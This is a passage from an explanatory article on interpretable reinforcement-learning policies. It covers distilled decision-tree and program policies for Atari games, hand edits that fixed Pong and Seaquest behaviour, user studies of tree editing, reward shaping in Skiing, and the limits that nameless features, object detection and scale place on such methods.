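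The tree described a SCoBot, so it couldn't prove anything about the image-based networks, but it did suggest an experiment to run on them. A surrogate of uncertain fidelity can therefore still help an investigator, as long as someone tests the original network afterwards. Reading the policy suggested a property that nobody had thought of checking, whereas proofs like the ones Bastani and colleagues made for their toy Pong tree cover every state but only for a property someone already has in mind.

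Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the normal game they averaged 17.5 points, about the same as the 17.2 averaged by agents that could use the opponent's position, so the agents had never needed the misleading cue. Soligo and colleagues came to a similar conclusion when they removed the cue from their own Pong network.

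The people who spotted this fault had designed the system and knew what its inputs meant. The experiment doesn't show how often an operator or an outside investigator would notice a rule like this, especially in a larger tree.

### Correcting a program by hand

Delfosse and colleagues had to train a new agent, but when a policy is written as a program, a person can sometimes correct it directly. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes INTERPRETER, a method that copies a network into a small decision tree and prints it as Python code. Each test in the tree uses one input or the difference between two. In a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, its Pong program got higher ratings for interpretability and trust than three other readable policies. The researchers also edited programs for three Atari games.

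On Pong, one of the program's six questions used the height of the opponent's paddle. The researchers replaced this with the height of the ball, without retraining anything. The edited program played as well as the original in the normal game, and its performance didn't drop in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The edit was easy because the two heights are usually almost the same, so the old threshold still worked. If the researchers had replaced a height with a speed, they would have needed a new threshold.

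In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine and, according to the manual, should rescue as many divers as possible. The game rewards the agent for killing enemies but not for each diver it picks up, so both the network and its 32-node copy failed to bring divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up whenever a diver's horizontal coordinate is greater than zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

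The edit had the intended effect. But because the new line comes first, it overrides everything below it, including any rule for avoiding enemies. The rescue rate doesn't measure how often the submarine now collides with something on the way up, which an engineer would also want to know.

Tennis was too complicated for a single program of up to 64 nodes to match the network. The agent plays sometimes above the net and sometimes below it, so the researchers made a separate 32-node program for each side. They joined the two with a hand-written router that compares the players' heights on the screen. The combination did better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes. Each sub-policy's purpose is clear because a person chose when it would act, whereas readers of SMoSE's experts had to infer their purposes from the weights.

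In these cases, researchers edited programs that their own method had produced, whereas the kitchen experiment tested ordinary users. Between rounds, people in the editing group could change the tree's questions, its actions and their probabilities, and expand it to as many as 16 leaves. In the second kitchen, they scored higher than the group that could only look at the tree, and their scores improved over the four rounds. In the first kitchen, editing brought no significant improvement, although several people in the editing group beat the best score of anyone who played with the network.

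People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. Usability scores for the editing tool ranged from below 35 to above 75. Paleja and colleagues wrote a simple cooperative strategy by hand for the second kitchen, and it scored 408, well above any of the five groups. Editing improved a weak policy, but it didn't make up for poor training.

People can also change behaviour by using named inputs to write new rewards. In the game Skiing, the agent should pass between pairs of flags but is rewarded for this only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the agent's distance from the flags. Every term in this reward was easy to understand, but the agent unexpectedly learned to stop between the flags. Adding a reward for speed corrected this, and the average score rose from about −23,000 without guidance to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for human players.

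### Rules about inputs without names

The edits to Pong and Seaquest were possible because the programs referred to a ball and a diver. *ReShap*'s trees for Atari games have no such names. A convolutional network, a common type of network for processing images, compresses four video frames of 84 × 84 pixels into 16 numbers, which the tree takes as its inputs. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree is

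if F13 > 0.81 and F7 ≤ 1.97 and F11 ≤ 20.08, choose action 7

This rule is easy to follow, but nothing in it tells us whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. The researchers used a language model to explain the path in ordinary language. Its explanation repeats that F13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs. We can compare this with a path from the LunarLander tree, whose inputs are physical quantities:

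if vertical velocity ≤ −0.1 and angular velocity ≤ 0.02, fire the main engine

An engineer can see that the craft is falling and that the engine slows it down.

The Ms. Pac-Man tree also leaves out most of the calculation. It only explains what happens after a convolutional network has processed the image. A standard network of the type *ReShap* uses, with 16 outputs, has about 128,000 parameters. A large router that chooses among simple linear rules similarly hides the difficult part of a policy.

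We could try to name the features by checking which objects they follow, but this can fail where a name matters most. Suppose a feature in a Pong agent rises and falls with the ball. It will also rise and fall with the opponent's paddle, because the two move together. If we label it "height of the ball", the tree will look sensible even if the feature actually follows the paddle. To tell which one it follows, we have to change one without the other, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent.

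SCoBots and INTERPRETER avoid nameless features by using lists of objects. For Atari, a tool called OCAtari reads these lists from the game's memory with almost no errors. A robot with a camera can't do this, so it needs a vision system, usually another neural network, to find the objects. Anyone reading the policy then has to trust that the object it labels as the ball is the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable detector by making it miss objects 5% of the time and adding random errors to their positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels. Agents trained with these errors performed about as well as agents trained without them on every game except Kangaroo. These agents chose their actions with a network, so the result doesn't show how well a tree copes with the same errors.

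Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. If it leaves out Seaquest's oxygen gauge, no policy can learn to use the gauge. A list of moving objects doesn't describe the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze. Trees depend especially heavily on these choices because an ordinary tree can't calculate the distance between two positions, as a network can. Without the ready-made distances and other relations, the tree versions of SCoBots got worse on six of nine games, while the network versions got worse on only one.

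Inputs with clear names can still combine into a quantity with no clear meaning. INTERPRETER copied an expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. The rule applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chooses exactly the same actions, but its first test is whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. A farmer would understand both inputs, but probably not the result of subtracting one from the other.

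### How large are the cases that work?

The trees that helped people predict an agent's actions had at most eight leaves. The Seaquest program that researchers corrected by hand had 32 nodes, and the Tennis policy consisted of two programs of that size. The largest networks in which a readable policy helped uncover a fault were the image-based Pong players, which have about 1.7 million parameters in their standard form, but the tree that revealed the fault came from a much smaller network.

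There is much less evidence for robots. INTERPRETER's programs matched the networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but couldn't control Walker2d or Hopper, even with 64 nodes. None of the user studies asked people to predict, debug or edit a walking controller.

The studies didn't involve deployed controllers either. *ReShap* lists its restriction to virtual environments as a limitation, and Ringer and Tokic leave the use of pruned trees in critical settings to future work. The fertiliser program is presented as a real-life use case, but it ran only in the simulator. An agricultural expert confirmed that the inputs it relied on made sense. However, the program copied a rule that a person had written, so this doesn't show that an expert could check a policy that an agent had learned by itself.
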